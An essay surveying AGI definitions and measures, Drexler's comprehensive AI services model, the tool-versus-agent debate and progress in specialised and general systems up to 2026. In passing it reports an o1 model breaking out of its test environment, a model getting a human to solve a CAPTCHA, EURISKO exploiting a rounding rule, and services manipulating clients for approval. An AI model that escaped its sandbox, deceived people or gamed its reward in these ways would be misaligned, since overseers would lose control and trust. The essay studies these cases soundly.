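Psychologists have a long list of human abilities and tests for them, and an AI can take much the same tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI out of ten on each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. A total of 100 means AGI.

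| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, so it could help an engineer with a hard calculation but would remember nothing about the project the next day. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system like that can be generally intelligent. With equal weights, a system with no lasting memory but perfect scores for everything else would still get 90 out of 100. *A Coherence-Based Measure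 of AGI* (2025) also objects to using a simple average. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 zero, which seems too harsh for a system that could do so much.

Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by letting it search its own notes. Reynolds regards this as faking persistence, but in Design Conductor the program around the models gave them a long-term memory good enough to finish a processor. An examiner who accepts such notes would give a late-2026 agent a much higher score than one who tests the model alone. The 2025 scores are old, though *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on them in November 2026.

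OpenROAD and AlphaFold would score almost nothing on the measure by Hendrycks and colleagues, because well-educated adults are not expected to lay out chips or predict protein shapes. The lunar factory would also score badly, because the measure leaves out six physical or sensory domains in order to assess the mind rather than its sensors and motors. The factory might earn a point for remembering procedures, the area in which GPT-5 scored zero.

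Counting physical abilities changes a generality score a great deal. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score that gives half its weight to sensing and moving and the other half to the average of several kinds of reasoning. Even with perfect reasoning, a language model without a body would score only 0.5, the same as a robot with full marks for sensing and moving and none for reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their own score does not directly predict automation.

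### Counting human decisions

Legg and Hutter remark that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had done a lot of work on it. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, bases a measure on that work. He counts hyperparameters, the settings that people choose because the system does not learn them from data, such as how fast a network should learn or how many layers it should have. His adaptivity index is:

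*α* = (1 − *h*/*h*ₘₐₓ) × *ρ*

Here *h* is the average number of settings people have to choose for a new task, *h*ₘₐₓ is the number for a system built and tuned by hand for that task, and *ρ* is the system's performance as a fraction of the hand-tuned system's. If the hand-tuned system has 50 settings and the adaptive one has five and performs 95 per cent as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

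Kriuk distinguishes adaptivity from flexibility and generality. A flexible system can do many tasks once people have configured it, while an adaptive one configures itself. A general system covers a wide class of problems, but a system that solves only one type of equation can still be adaptive if it chooses its own method for each case. The index is therefore always relative to a set of tasks. OpenROAD could score close to 1 for digital circuits but would score zero for bridges. Similarly, AlphaFold could score close to 1 for proteins but would score zero for poems.

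Kriuk admits that the index is crude and that developers can cheat by moving their choices into the training stage. The index also treats all settings alike, although deciding what a chip is for may take months and choosing a learning rate may take a minute. For language models, he counts the choice of a prompt template as a setting, which seems too strict when the prompt only says what the user wants. Design Conductor needed a requirements document, but a human engineer would have needed one too. A fairer count would include only help that a competent colleague would not need.

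With that correction, Kriuk's approach comes closest of these measures to measuring whether an industry can run without people. The lunar factory would score well on routine work and badly on unforeseen faults, since each such fault needs a person, and an average over all tasks would hide that difference.

### Where the grades conflict

Morris and colleagues graded compilers and AlphaFold themselves. The other grades here are estimates based on each definition.

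| Measure | Silicon compiler | AlphaFold | Lunar factory | Late-2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and breadth grid | Level 0, not AI | Level 5, narrow | Narrow | General, probably Level 2 or higher |
| Degrees of breadth | G.1 | G.1 | G.2 or G.3 | G.4 |
| Reward over all environments | Near zero | Near zero | Low | Highest of the four |
| Learning efficiency | None | Low | Fair within its job | Depends on whether training counts |
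| Human ability profile | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% | Probably above 57% |
| Human decisions per new task | Few for circuits | Few for proteins | Few until something unexpected happens | Few for many tasks |

The measures differ most on AlphaFold. It outperforms every human expert at predicting protein structures, but it ranks below a robot with the learning ability of a mouse on two of the measures. These results are compatible because those two measures assess what a system could learn to do, rather than what it can already do.

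The lunar factory never rates highly for generality, although it would change the world more than a protein predictor would. The late-2026 model is general by some definitions, but Hendrycks and colleagues' definition counts it as AGI only if it scores 100. Someone who builds a factory around the model could therefore claim or deny that the factory depends on AGI, depending on the definition.

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) examine how well artificial systems take in and use information to reach goals. They recommend against placing systems as different as a swarm of delivery robots and a language model on a single human-level scale. They would judge each by the demands of its own domain and compare the two through profiles with several dimensions. For an automated industry, the most useful profile would show which of its jobs the machines can do and how often people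 have to step in when a job changes.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

David Wolpert's 1996 "No Free Lunch" theorem seems to show that no machine can be general. It implies that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem.

Imagine a program that inspects bolts in batches of three. It tests the first two and has to guess whether the third is sound or cracked. Each bolt can be either, so there are eight possible batches. Whatever the first two bolts are like, two of these batches fit, one with a sound third bolt and one with a cracked one. A program that guesses the third bolt is like the second is therefore right about four of the eight batches, and so is a program that guesses the opposite. The same is true of any program that always makes a definite guess, however intelligent it is.

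The proof assumes that all eight batches are equally likely. But if all the bolts in a batch come from one machine, which either works or doesn't, then all three are sound or all three are cracked, and only two of the eight batches can occur. With no change to either program, the first is then always right and the second always wrong.

People often use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that general-purpose learning algorithms cannot exist. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show that this argument fails if simpler problems are more likely than complicated ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is true of real problems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. If real data were drawn at random from all possible data, hardly any of it could be compressed. At most one random string in 512 has a description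 at least ten bits shorter than itself. Real datasets compress very well, so they cannot plausibly be random draws.

Goldblum and colleagues also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks fitted the correct answers more readily than random ones and could predict new cases. GPT-3 assigned much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained language models with random weights had a similar bias. Real problems apparently share enough structure for one learner to do well on many of them, but this doesn't show that a general learner will be the best choice for any particular job.

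### Are humans general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the term AGI wrongly treats human intelligence as general. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival, so people find walking easy and chess hard, while computers find the reverse. People call Magnus Carlsen good at chess because they compare him with other people, but an ordinary computer can now beat him. Bats can navigate by echo far better than people can. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a definition based on human abilities is not general, and that a definition covering everything computable requires something the No Free Lunch theorem rules out. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none available for each of infinitely many tasks.

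Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already objected to this line of argument, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis distinguishes universal intelligence, which does well in every environment, from general intelligence, which can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He says human brains have general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

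That is true but proves little, because nearly all possible functions are patternless tables of inputs and outputs that nobody would want to learn. Failing at them is no handicap for a person or a factory. The No Free Lunch theorem also doesn't count against Legg and Hutter's definition, because their formula gives more weight to simple environments, which breaks an assumption the theorem needs. The energy argument is also weaker than it looks, because learning one task can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that this happens when tasks share structure, though they warn that unrelated tasks can interfere with each other.

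The chess example confuses performance with breadth. Carlsen plays worse than a computer, but he can play, and he could also learn accountancy. People also wrote the programs that beat him. Humans extend their abilities by building machines, and this kind of generality matters most in engineering.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that "general" means nothing until someone says what it covers. Their practical case for specialists is also strong. With a fixed budget, a system that concentrates on protein folding should do it better than one that must also fold laundry, and AlphaFold's success fits this. But they make an exception for broad systems that contain specialised parts, and many large models fit that description. Goldblum and colleagues see the opposite trend in the history of machine learning, with one type of network taking over jobs that once needed separate designs.

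Goldfeder and colleagues also propose a more ambitious goal than their title suggests. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and would also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how fast it learns, much as Chollet does. Such a system would meet and exceed most definitions of AGI, so their argument doesn't support plans that depend on machines staying narrow.

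### How European law draws the line

Regulators cannot wait for researchers to agree on where general capability begins, because companies need to know which rules apply before they release a model. The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as showing "significant generality" and competently performing "a wide range of distinct tasks". The full definition, quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range.

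The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out on 18 July, about two weeks before the rules took effect. Under them, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The B200 chip described earlier would take about 19 months at full speed to do that many calculations. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that such a model would "indicatively" be general-purpose. The site also reported that Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models that had used that much computing.

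An earlier draft set the figure at 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission – Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission's tenfold increase did not change what any model could do, so the number is a matter of administrative convenience. The Act presumes that models above a separate figure, 10²⁵, have "high-impact capabilities" and may pose risks to society as a whole. According to another law firm, Slaughter and May, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

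Only one of the four example systems, the late-2026 model, meets the test. AlphaFold would fail however large its training run, because it produces protein structures rather than text, images or video. OpenROAD and the lunar robots' controllers fail for the same reason. These results are sensible, but the test does not measure breadth or performance.

Wang and colleagues distinguish task-specific from general-purpose systems by how developers train them. Developers usually train a task-specific system on examples with known answers to one question, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. They train a general-purpose system to predict hidden parts of its training data, such as missing words, and it can then do many tasks that nobody trained it for. If a bank later adapts that system to do nothing except assess loans, Wang and colleagues still call it general-purpose because of how developers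 originally trained it.

Wang and colleagues doubt that generality is a good thing to regulate. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents, and the dangers have little in common. The amount of computing is easy to measure but often a poor guide to any of them. A task-specific system is easier to check, because an examiner can compare its answers with known results for the one job it does. Wang and colleagues would have regulators start from how a system is used and what effects it has, and use technical thresholds sparingly. Under that approach a self-expanding factory would get close attention even if nothing in it was very intelligent.

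## Can many limited AI services do the work of a general agent?

The measures in the previous section apply to one system at a time, but an industry uses many systems, which together can do far more than any one of them. Drexler (2019) bases an account of advanced AI on this in *Reframing Superintelligence*. At the time, many researchers who worried about AI pictured a single machine that would improve itself until it far surpassed humanity and then pursue its own goals. Drexler proposed an alternative, comprehensive AI services, in which many AI systems would each perform a bounded task and some would develop new systems for new tasks. Together, they would eventually be able to do anything a general intelligence could.

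An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request, defined by what it delivers rather than how it works. One of Drexler's main examples is translation. A translation service receives a text, returns it in another language and stops. To translate extremely well, it might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry, engineering and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only for translating. This breadth of knowledge makes it hard to classify as narrow AI, even though its task is limited.

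### How services could add up to general intelligence

Researchers develop AI by defining a problem, training a system, testing it and watching how it performs in use. Drexler argues that if AI can gradually take over human tasks in general, it can take over these too. AI would then speed up its own development without any system modifying itself, much as better machine tools help engineers make better machine tools. Drexler cites programs from 2017 that searched automatically for better neural-network designs, though only among possibilities that people had defined. He expected fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time.

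Drexler also sketches how the collection could respond to a request. Neural networks represent words, images or products as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar things. If developers represented tasks and services in this way, a request could go to the service whose numbers matched it most closely. One method he cites finds the hundred closest matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds. If no existing service were close enough, the request would go to a service that can train a new one, which takes longer and uses more resources the first time. If that failed, it would go to a broader and slower research service, which might try new kinds of network or training.

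This addresses a problem with the interstellar probes, where a fixed set of narrow programs could handle only the tasks that someone had listed before launch. But it does so by making one part of the collection very general. To develop a repair for an unfamiliar fault, a service has to work out what went wrong and judge whether the repair is any good.

Drexler acknowledges that the "C" for "comprehensive" in his model of AI services is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and that such a set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". Citing him to show that narrow AI is enough for a fully automated economy therefore misreads him. He assumes general AI, possibly far beyond human level, and rejects only the idea that it has to be a unitary agent, one system that contains all the abilities, improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

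Under the services model, developers can also handle rare faults in a more mundane way, by pooling the experience of a thousand machines, correcting the software once and sending the correction to all of them. A fault that each machine would meet once in ten years turns up about twice a week in a fleet of that size, so it is worth having people solve it by hand the first time. Drexler's example is self-driving cars. The lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues planned could benefit in the same way once it had many identical robots, but a probe alone in another galaxy could not, because it would have no other machines to learn from.

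### Dividing up a design task

In chapter 26 Drexler applies the model to engineering design. This looks like a bad case for him, because a good design system has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people, and a machine with those abilities could in theory talk people into carrying out plans of its own. His answer is to split the job up. Suppose a town wants a footbridge:

1. To specify the bridge, one service asks the town's officials what they want, and another turns the answers into technical requirements such as span, load and budget. The officials may revise their wishes once they learn what these would cost.
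2. Other services propose designs, starting where possible from a library of earlier ones.
3. Simulators test each proposal and score it against the requirements, including those too obvious for anyone to have mentioned, such as that the bridge should not sway alarmingly. The services go back and forth between proposing and testing many times.
4. Separate services criticise the surviving designs by looking for ways they could fail or do harm, and compare them with designs from competing systems.
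5. The officials choose among several options with different costs, benefits and risks, or ask for changes.

After the town has built the bridge, data on its performance helps developers improve the design services. Drexler points out that human engineering organisations already divide their work in much this way. He argues that a single general agent would have to do the same tasks internally: "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." He expects the real division to be much finer, because the methods for designing a chip differ from those for designing an aircraft frame or synthesising a chemical.

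None of these services has the task of improving itself or of bringing about some state of the world. Drexler expects developers to favour services that do their own job quickly and cheaply, so a service that spent effort on anything else would be at a disadvantage. This should remove wasteful behaviour, but not behaviour that raises the score in an unwanted way. EURISKO was still doing its task when it gave its ships 101 crew to exploit a rounding rule. Much of the scheme's safety therefore depends on critics noticing what the simulators miss.

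A service could also win approval for a bad design by describing it attractively. To prevent this, Drexler proposes in chapter 25 that developers reward a service only for *V*, how good the result will be if the client accepts its proposal. A service rewarded for results in the world will maximise *P* × *V*, where *P* is the chance that the client accepts. Suppose one bridge is worth 10 to the town but has a 30 per cent chance of approval, while a flashier one is worth 6 and has a 90 per cent chance. The products are 3 and 5.4, so the service does better by promoting the flashier bridge, and better still by learning to manipulate officials. If developers reward *V* alone, the service does best by proposing the better bridge and gains nothing from manipulation.

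Developers would have to estimate *V* for designs that nobody had built, so they would again depend on the simulators. Drexler also admits that competition may undermine the arrangement, because companies make money from services that clients like, and many clients can like bad advice.

### Why Drexler sees little value in AGI agents

In chapter 12 Drexler argues that AI can improve AI through ordinary research and development, and that customers want services rather than AGI agents. He is answering the common claims that self-improving AI will almost inevitably produce such agents, or that they will be too useful to resist. Someone who needs a spacecraft gains nothing from the designer's ability to write a symphony. He argues that AGI agents add "no compelling value" to the services that companies and armies compete to have. With separate services, engineers can also test each part, limit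 the information it receives, and have independently developed systems check one another.

Drexler still thinks general agents will probably arrive "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI. He also thinks good AI services would make such agents easier to build, and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He hopes that very capable services will come first and help people prepare their defences.

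Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed this hope with the computer engineer Wei Dai in the comments on Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Dai asked why there would be time to prepare, since someone could combine services into an agent as soon as the services were good enough. Shah suggested that Drexler thought the agent would not be much more capable than the services. Dai replied that ordinary policing and military defence would then be enough, and Drexler would not have needed to discuss special defences against AGI at such length. Dai's best guess was that Drexler thought an AGI agent, unlike the services, would require conceptual breakthroughs.

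Chapter 14 lists dangers that remain even if nobody builds an AGI agent. Criminals and hostile states could use the services. Services could disrupt employment, privacy and military security, or become so seductive that people welcome what harms them. Several services working together might begin to behave like an agent without being designed to. Drexler considers it a particularly difficult problem that people may deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. In the footbridge example, every service could have a strictly bounded task while the company running them had no such limit.

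### What changed between 1986 and 2026

Drexler distinguished technical AI from social AI in 1986, but the design system of 2019 combines the two, because it has to hold a conversation, interpret vague wishes and predict what people will approve of. By then he had also stopped treating general AI as too unpredictable to include.

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) draws together 27 articles he wrote over two years. It describes intelligence as a resource that expands people's capacity to design, produce and adapt complex systems. *AI Prospects*, his outline of the series, had already proposed treating AGI as a set of extensible capabilities instead of a human-like entity. The 2026 framework extends the division of labour from chapter 26 to any large project. Several AI planners propose competing plans, people choose among them with help from AI advisers, specialised systems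 carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets and authority, and other systems monitor the results. He compares this to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding everything.

| | 1986 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work of AI | Engineering design | Any task, including developing AI | Any large project |
| What Drexler sets aside | Human-like AI | The unitary agent | Agents with open-ended goals |
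| Main reason | Engineering doesn't need it, and nobody can predict it | Services can do the same work more safely | Structured teams of AI systems can do the work and stay under control |

Molecular manufacturing, the main subject in 1986, appears only in the notes of the 2026 essay, as a longer-term prospect. But Drexler's argument has kept much the same form. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, noticed that the services model resembles Drexler's revision of nanotechnology. In both cases, Drexler replaced a frightening independent machine, the free-living replicator or the self-improving AI, with a system that produces the same benefits under outside direction.

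Drexler argues in the 2026 essay that a well-designed organisation of AI systems can be trustworthy even if its members are not. This depends on how independent the members are. If three reviewers each miss a dangerous flaw one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, all three will miss it one time in ten. Drexler therefore wants critics with different training and opposing roles, and limited communication between them.

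He produced the essay using a small-scale version of the arrangement he recommends. He had the language model Claude identify and summarise the core of his articles, then directed the revisions and edited the result.

### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

The dispute over whether advanced AI has to be an agent predates Drexler's writing on AI services. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donations to the institute, an AI safety organisation now called MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute neglected tool AI, which informs or assists people, or does a bounded task, without pursuing goals of its own. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore it, and the program has no goal that deceiving the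 driver would serve.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation, which finds the action that would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. In nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, so they can choose whether to build a tool or an agent. Karnofsky thought "tool-AGI" should be the default picture of how AGI would work. Like Drexler's services, his tools could be extremely broad despite their limited agency.

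Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most of the difficulty is in the calculation. No program can check every possible action, so the answer depends on how it searches. To produce better plans than human experts, a tool would need to do original research. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to show that twenty moves are always enough to solve it.

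He also doubted that people could judge the answers. If a program predicted that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cured cancer, nobody could verify that the protein would fold into the right shape, let alone that it would work. AlphaFold can now help with the first check, which supports Drexler's idea of using one system to examine another's work, but it can't show whether the protein cures cancer. Rewarding a tool for accurate, understandable predictions might not help either. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a program that predicts a sick person is certain to die. The patient gives up on hearing this and dies, so the prediction comes true.

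Yudkowsky's simplest point is that most ordinary software acts without waiting for human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Factory robots, he remarked, do the work themselves instead of suggesting movements to workers. This is a serious objection for engineering-scale automation, since somebody or something has to do the physical work. A tool could design the factory, but the factory would not be automated if its machines only gave advice.

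### The pull toward agents

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a program's search for plans can be dangerous even if the program is not instructed to act on them. A powerful enough search may find a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted, and a person may then carry it out without seeing what is wrong. The program might also have to plan its own search, and those internal plans could include harmful steps such as seizing more computing power.

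*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the best plan has to consider every resource its user owns, and that the most valuable of these may be the tool itself, so the best plan could be to put the tool in charge. *Tools versus agents* accepts that tools work well for finding routes but argues that agents are much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments. In engineering, the result of one experiment determines what to try next, so a pure tool would have to wait for a person after each one.

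Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the most thorough case that agents will displace tools. Part of the case is economic. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process can save no more time than that step takes. If a 12-hour design run like Design Conductor's also needed an hour of human review, even an infinitely fast agent would make the whole job only 13 times faster. As the agent improves, review takes up a larger share of the total time, so the owner has more to gain by dropping it.

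Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people and computers play as teams. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the human partner picked from moves that the computer suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of their opponents' human members. But everyone in chess agrees on what counts as winning, whereas in the footbridge example the officials' wishes help determine which design is best, which is why Drexler calls human oversight in design a source of value. People may well drop out of steps that have a clear measure of success and remain in steps where success depends on what they want.

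Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run can learn more from the same effort. For example, a medical trial that adjusts to its early results can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, because an agent can always imitate a tool by not acting.

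Gwern's argument is convincing about performance, but it uses a broader idea of agency than Karnofsky's. Gwern counts a neural network focusing on one part of its input as an action. A system could make millions of these internal choices and still do nothing in the world except return a document. The argument is much stronger for research that requires experiments than for a design task whose data is already complete. The proof also leaves out the harm a disastrous action could do, and avoiding that harm was the reason people wanted tools.

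### Ngo and Shah on the services model

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agreed with Drexler that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but doubted that services would stay ahead. His central objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

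Ngo thought many tasks could not be divided the way Drexler divides design. His own reply to Drexler was an example, because writing it required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it constantly and draw on much of his background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another write the essay. He also thought that people use the same mental faculties for most of their work, so if many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine them in one system.

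He also expected pressure to remove people. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, a company has little reason to employ one, and it might give the combined system an unbounded goal such as maximising the company's share price. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Finally, some service has to choose and combine the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow complicated plans for a long time, so it would closely resemble the agent that the model was meant to avoid. Drexler could answer that this service is itself a set of bounded services, but Ngo doubted that such a set would be competitive.

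Shah also expected services to arrive first, but thought a unified agent would eventually beat them at most tasks. He based this on deep learning's history in computer vision and language processing, where training one system end to end, from input to result, had outperformed combining separately designed parts. In chapter 17, Drexler had granted that end-to-end training was powerful for particular tasks, but asked why anyone would expect an advantage from training a single undifferentiated system for conversation, driving and AI research at once.

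Dai also asked Shah about a planning service. If someone asked it for a plan to cure cancer, why would being a bounded service keep it from producing a plan that killed everyone? Shah answered that the dangerous steps would be in the plan, not in the service's own behaviour. He felt this would make them easier to find and fix, but admitted he couldn't really say why. One possible reason is that people can read a plan before they act on it, but that helps only if they understand it. Yudkowsky's cancer protein example raises the same problem.

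### Automated science under another name

In a 2021 essay on his blog, Karnofsky proposed the term PASTA, or "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", for AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He chose the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI, since he thought something narrower could be enough to transform the world. A PASTA would not have to be good at everything people do, and it could consist of many systems.

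This usefully separates effects from definitions, but it covers many activities. Scientists choose questions, design experiments, build equipment, interpret surprises and persuade each other. As with the programs for the interstellar probes, a collection that did all of this would come close to AGI, even if it couldn't do unrelated things such as raise a child. A forecast of PASTA therefore assumes less breadth than a forecast of AGI, but the difference is smaller than the name suggests. Karnofsky also warned that PASTA might be unsafe, because systems trained by trial and error might develop dangerous aims that nobody had intended.

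### How the predictions fit the agents of 2025 and 2026

Most AI agents of 2025 and 2026, including Design Conductor, rely on general-purpose models. Design Conductor is a good test of the predictions because it did the kind of work that Drexler describes in chapter 26. By his definition it is a service, with a bounded task and a fixed end. It also used OpenROAD, a much more specialised service.

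Drexler wrongly expected broad ability to come from many specialised systems. Language models gained much of it through one general training process, and developers then adapted them to particular roles. By 2023 he accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex, though it did not decisively refute it. Shah and Ngo were closer to the truth. The program that coordinates the tools in Design Conductor relies on models with broad knowledge, as Ngo thought an overseer would have to. But Shah's lesson from end-to-end training fits only partly, because the models still did better by running OpenROAD than by drawing the layout themselves.

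Karnofsky's picture fitted the early chatbots well, as they answered a question and waited for the next one. He was also right that calculation and action are separable, because the same model can write advice in one program and execute commands in another. But this separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, and developers quickly did so. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this happened because customers want agents and companies profit from them, as Gwern had predicted. The change didn't take the kind of conceptual breakthrough that Dai thought Drexler was counting on, so any period in which people had powerful services and no agents must have been short.

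Gwern's argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. The models acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting text that other people had written, without choosing experiments or acting on anything. Developers then made them better at long tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Tools and agents also turned out to be less distinct than either side had assumed. Gwern noted that GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only from stored text, and wrote that this made the danger of planning inside a tool seem less theoretical to him.

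Drexler writes in the 2026 essay that "agentic" workflows organise task-focused behaviour and don't pursue goals autonomously. Design Conductor fits this description, since people had set its goal. His claim that bounded tasks don't give rise to goals such as acquiring resources is less secure. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions a test in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix something that wasn't working, and a case in which an OpenAI model devised a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Both tasks were small and had a definite end, and going beyond the expected limits helped to finish them.

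Shah's summary had noted that a service may still adopt such a subgoal if doing so helps before the task ends. These cases show that a time limit and a modest assignment are not enough to keep a capable system within bounds, so permissions and monitoring have to provide much of the control. They don't show that the models had lasting goals of their own, as Yudkowsky's side fears future systems will.

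Of the parts of Drexler's scheme, Design Conductor reproduced the critics least well. Language models both designed and reviewed the circuit, so the reviewer may have shared some of the designer's blind spots. The simulator was a more independent check because its results did not depend on the models' judgement. But it could not show whether a processor slightly slower than required was still acceptable, since that depended on what someone wanted the processor for.

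## Has engineering been automated by specialised or by general systems?

General-purpose models and a specialised layout tool both contributed to Design Conductor's processor. The claim that narrow systems are enough to automate engineering can mean that the finished machine, such as a layout program or a welding robot, can be narrow. It can also mean that narrow systems can design such machines, which is a much stronger claim and is far less well supported by the record up to late 2026.

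### Specialised systems with a clear target

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimenters had found about 100,000 shapes by then but knew billions of amino-acid sequences. In a blind competition held every two years, entrants use sequences to predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have recently found but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error for the backbone of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant.

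AlphaFold's developers at Google DeepMind have published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Over 3 million researchers have used them, and the work earned a Nobel Prize in 2024 (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, *AlphaFold*, 2025).

AlphaFold 2 is the best evidence that a narrow system can do scientific work better than any person, but its developers worked in unusually good conditions. They had thousands of solved examples to train on and an objective way to score any answer, and other people had already picked the problem. They also built a lot of knowledge about proteins into the network. It compares each sequence with related ones, for example, and its design encourages the estimated distances between any three amino acids to fit together as a triangle. Someone who wanted a similar system for designing bridges would have to build it from scratch.

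AlphaFold did not make experimenters redundant either. Automating the prediction of protein structures seems to have given them more to do. Hassabis and colleagues cite an independent analysis suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40 per cent more new experimental structures than they otherwise would.

Chip layout also has measurable goals, such as short wires and a small area, and OpenROAD has automated it with specialised software. Researchers disagree about whether machine learning does the job better than older methods. In 2021 Google researchers reported in Nature that a neural network could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Andrew Kahng, who had led the OpenROAD project, later tested the method with colleagues and found that older optimisation techniques and commercial tools usually did better. Google's side replied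 that the test had left out the network's advance training and used far less computing power. Both sides were defending specialised software, so whichever is right, layout can be automated without a general system.

### Olympiad mathematics changes hands

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind had trained it on millions of problems, and it learned from each proof that passed the check.

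Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved three others, including the hardest in the contest, but neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

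A year later Google DeepMind entered a version of its general-purpose model Gemini, which scored 35. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. OpenAI's model also scored 35, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an investor then tried the problems on four other leading models, which all got full marks. One came from Axiom Math, a mathematics company, but the others included models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

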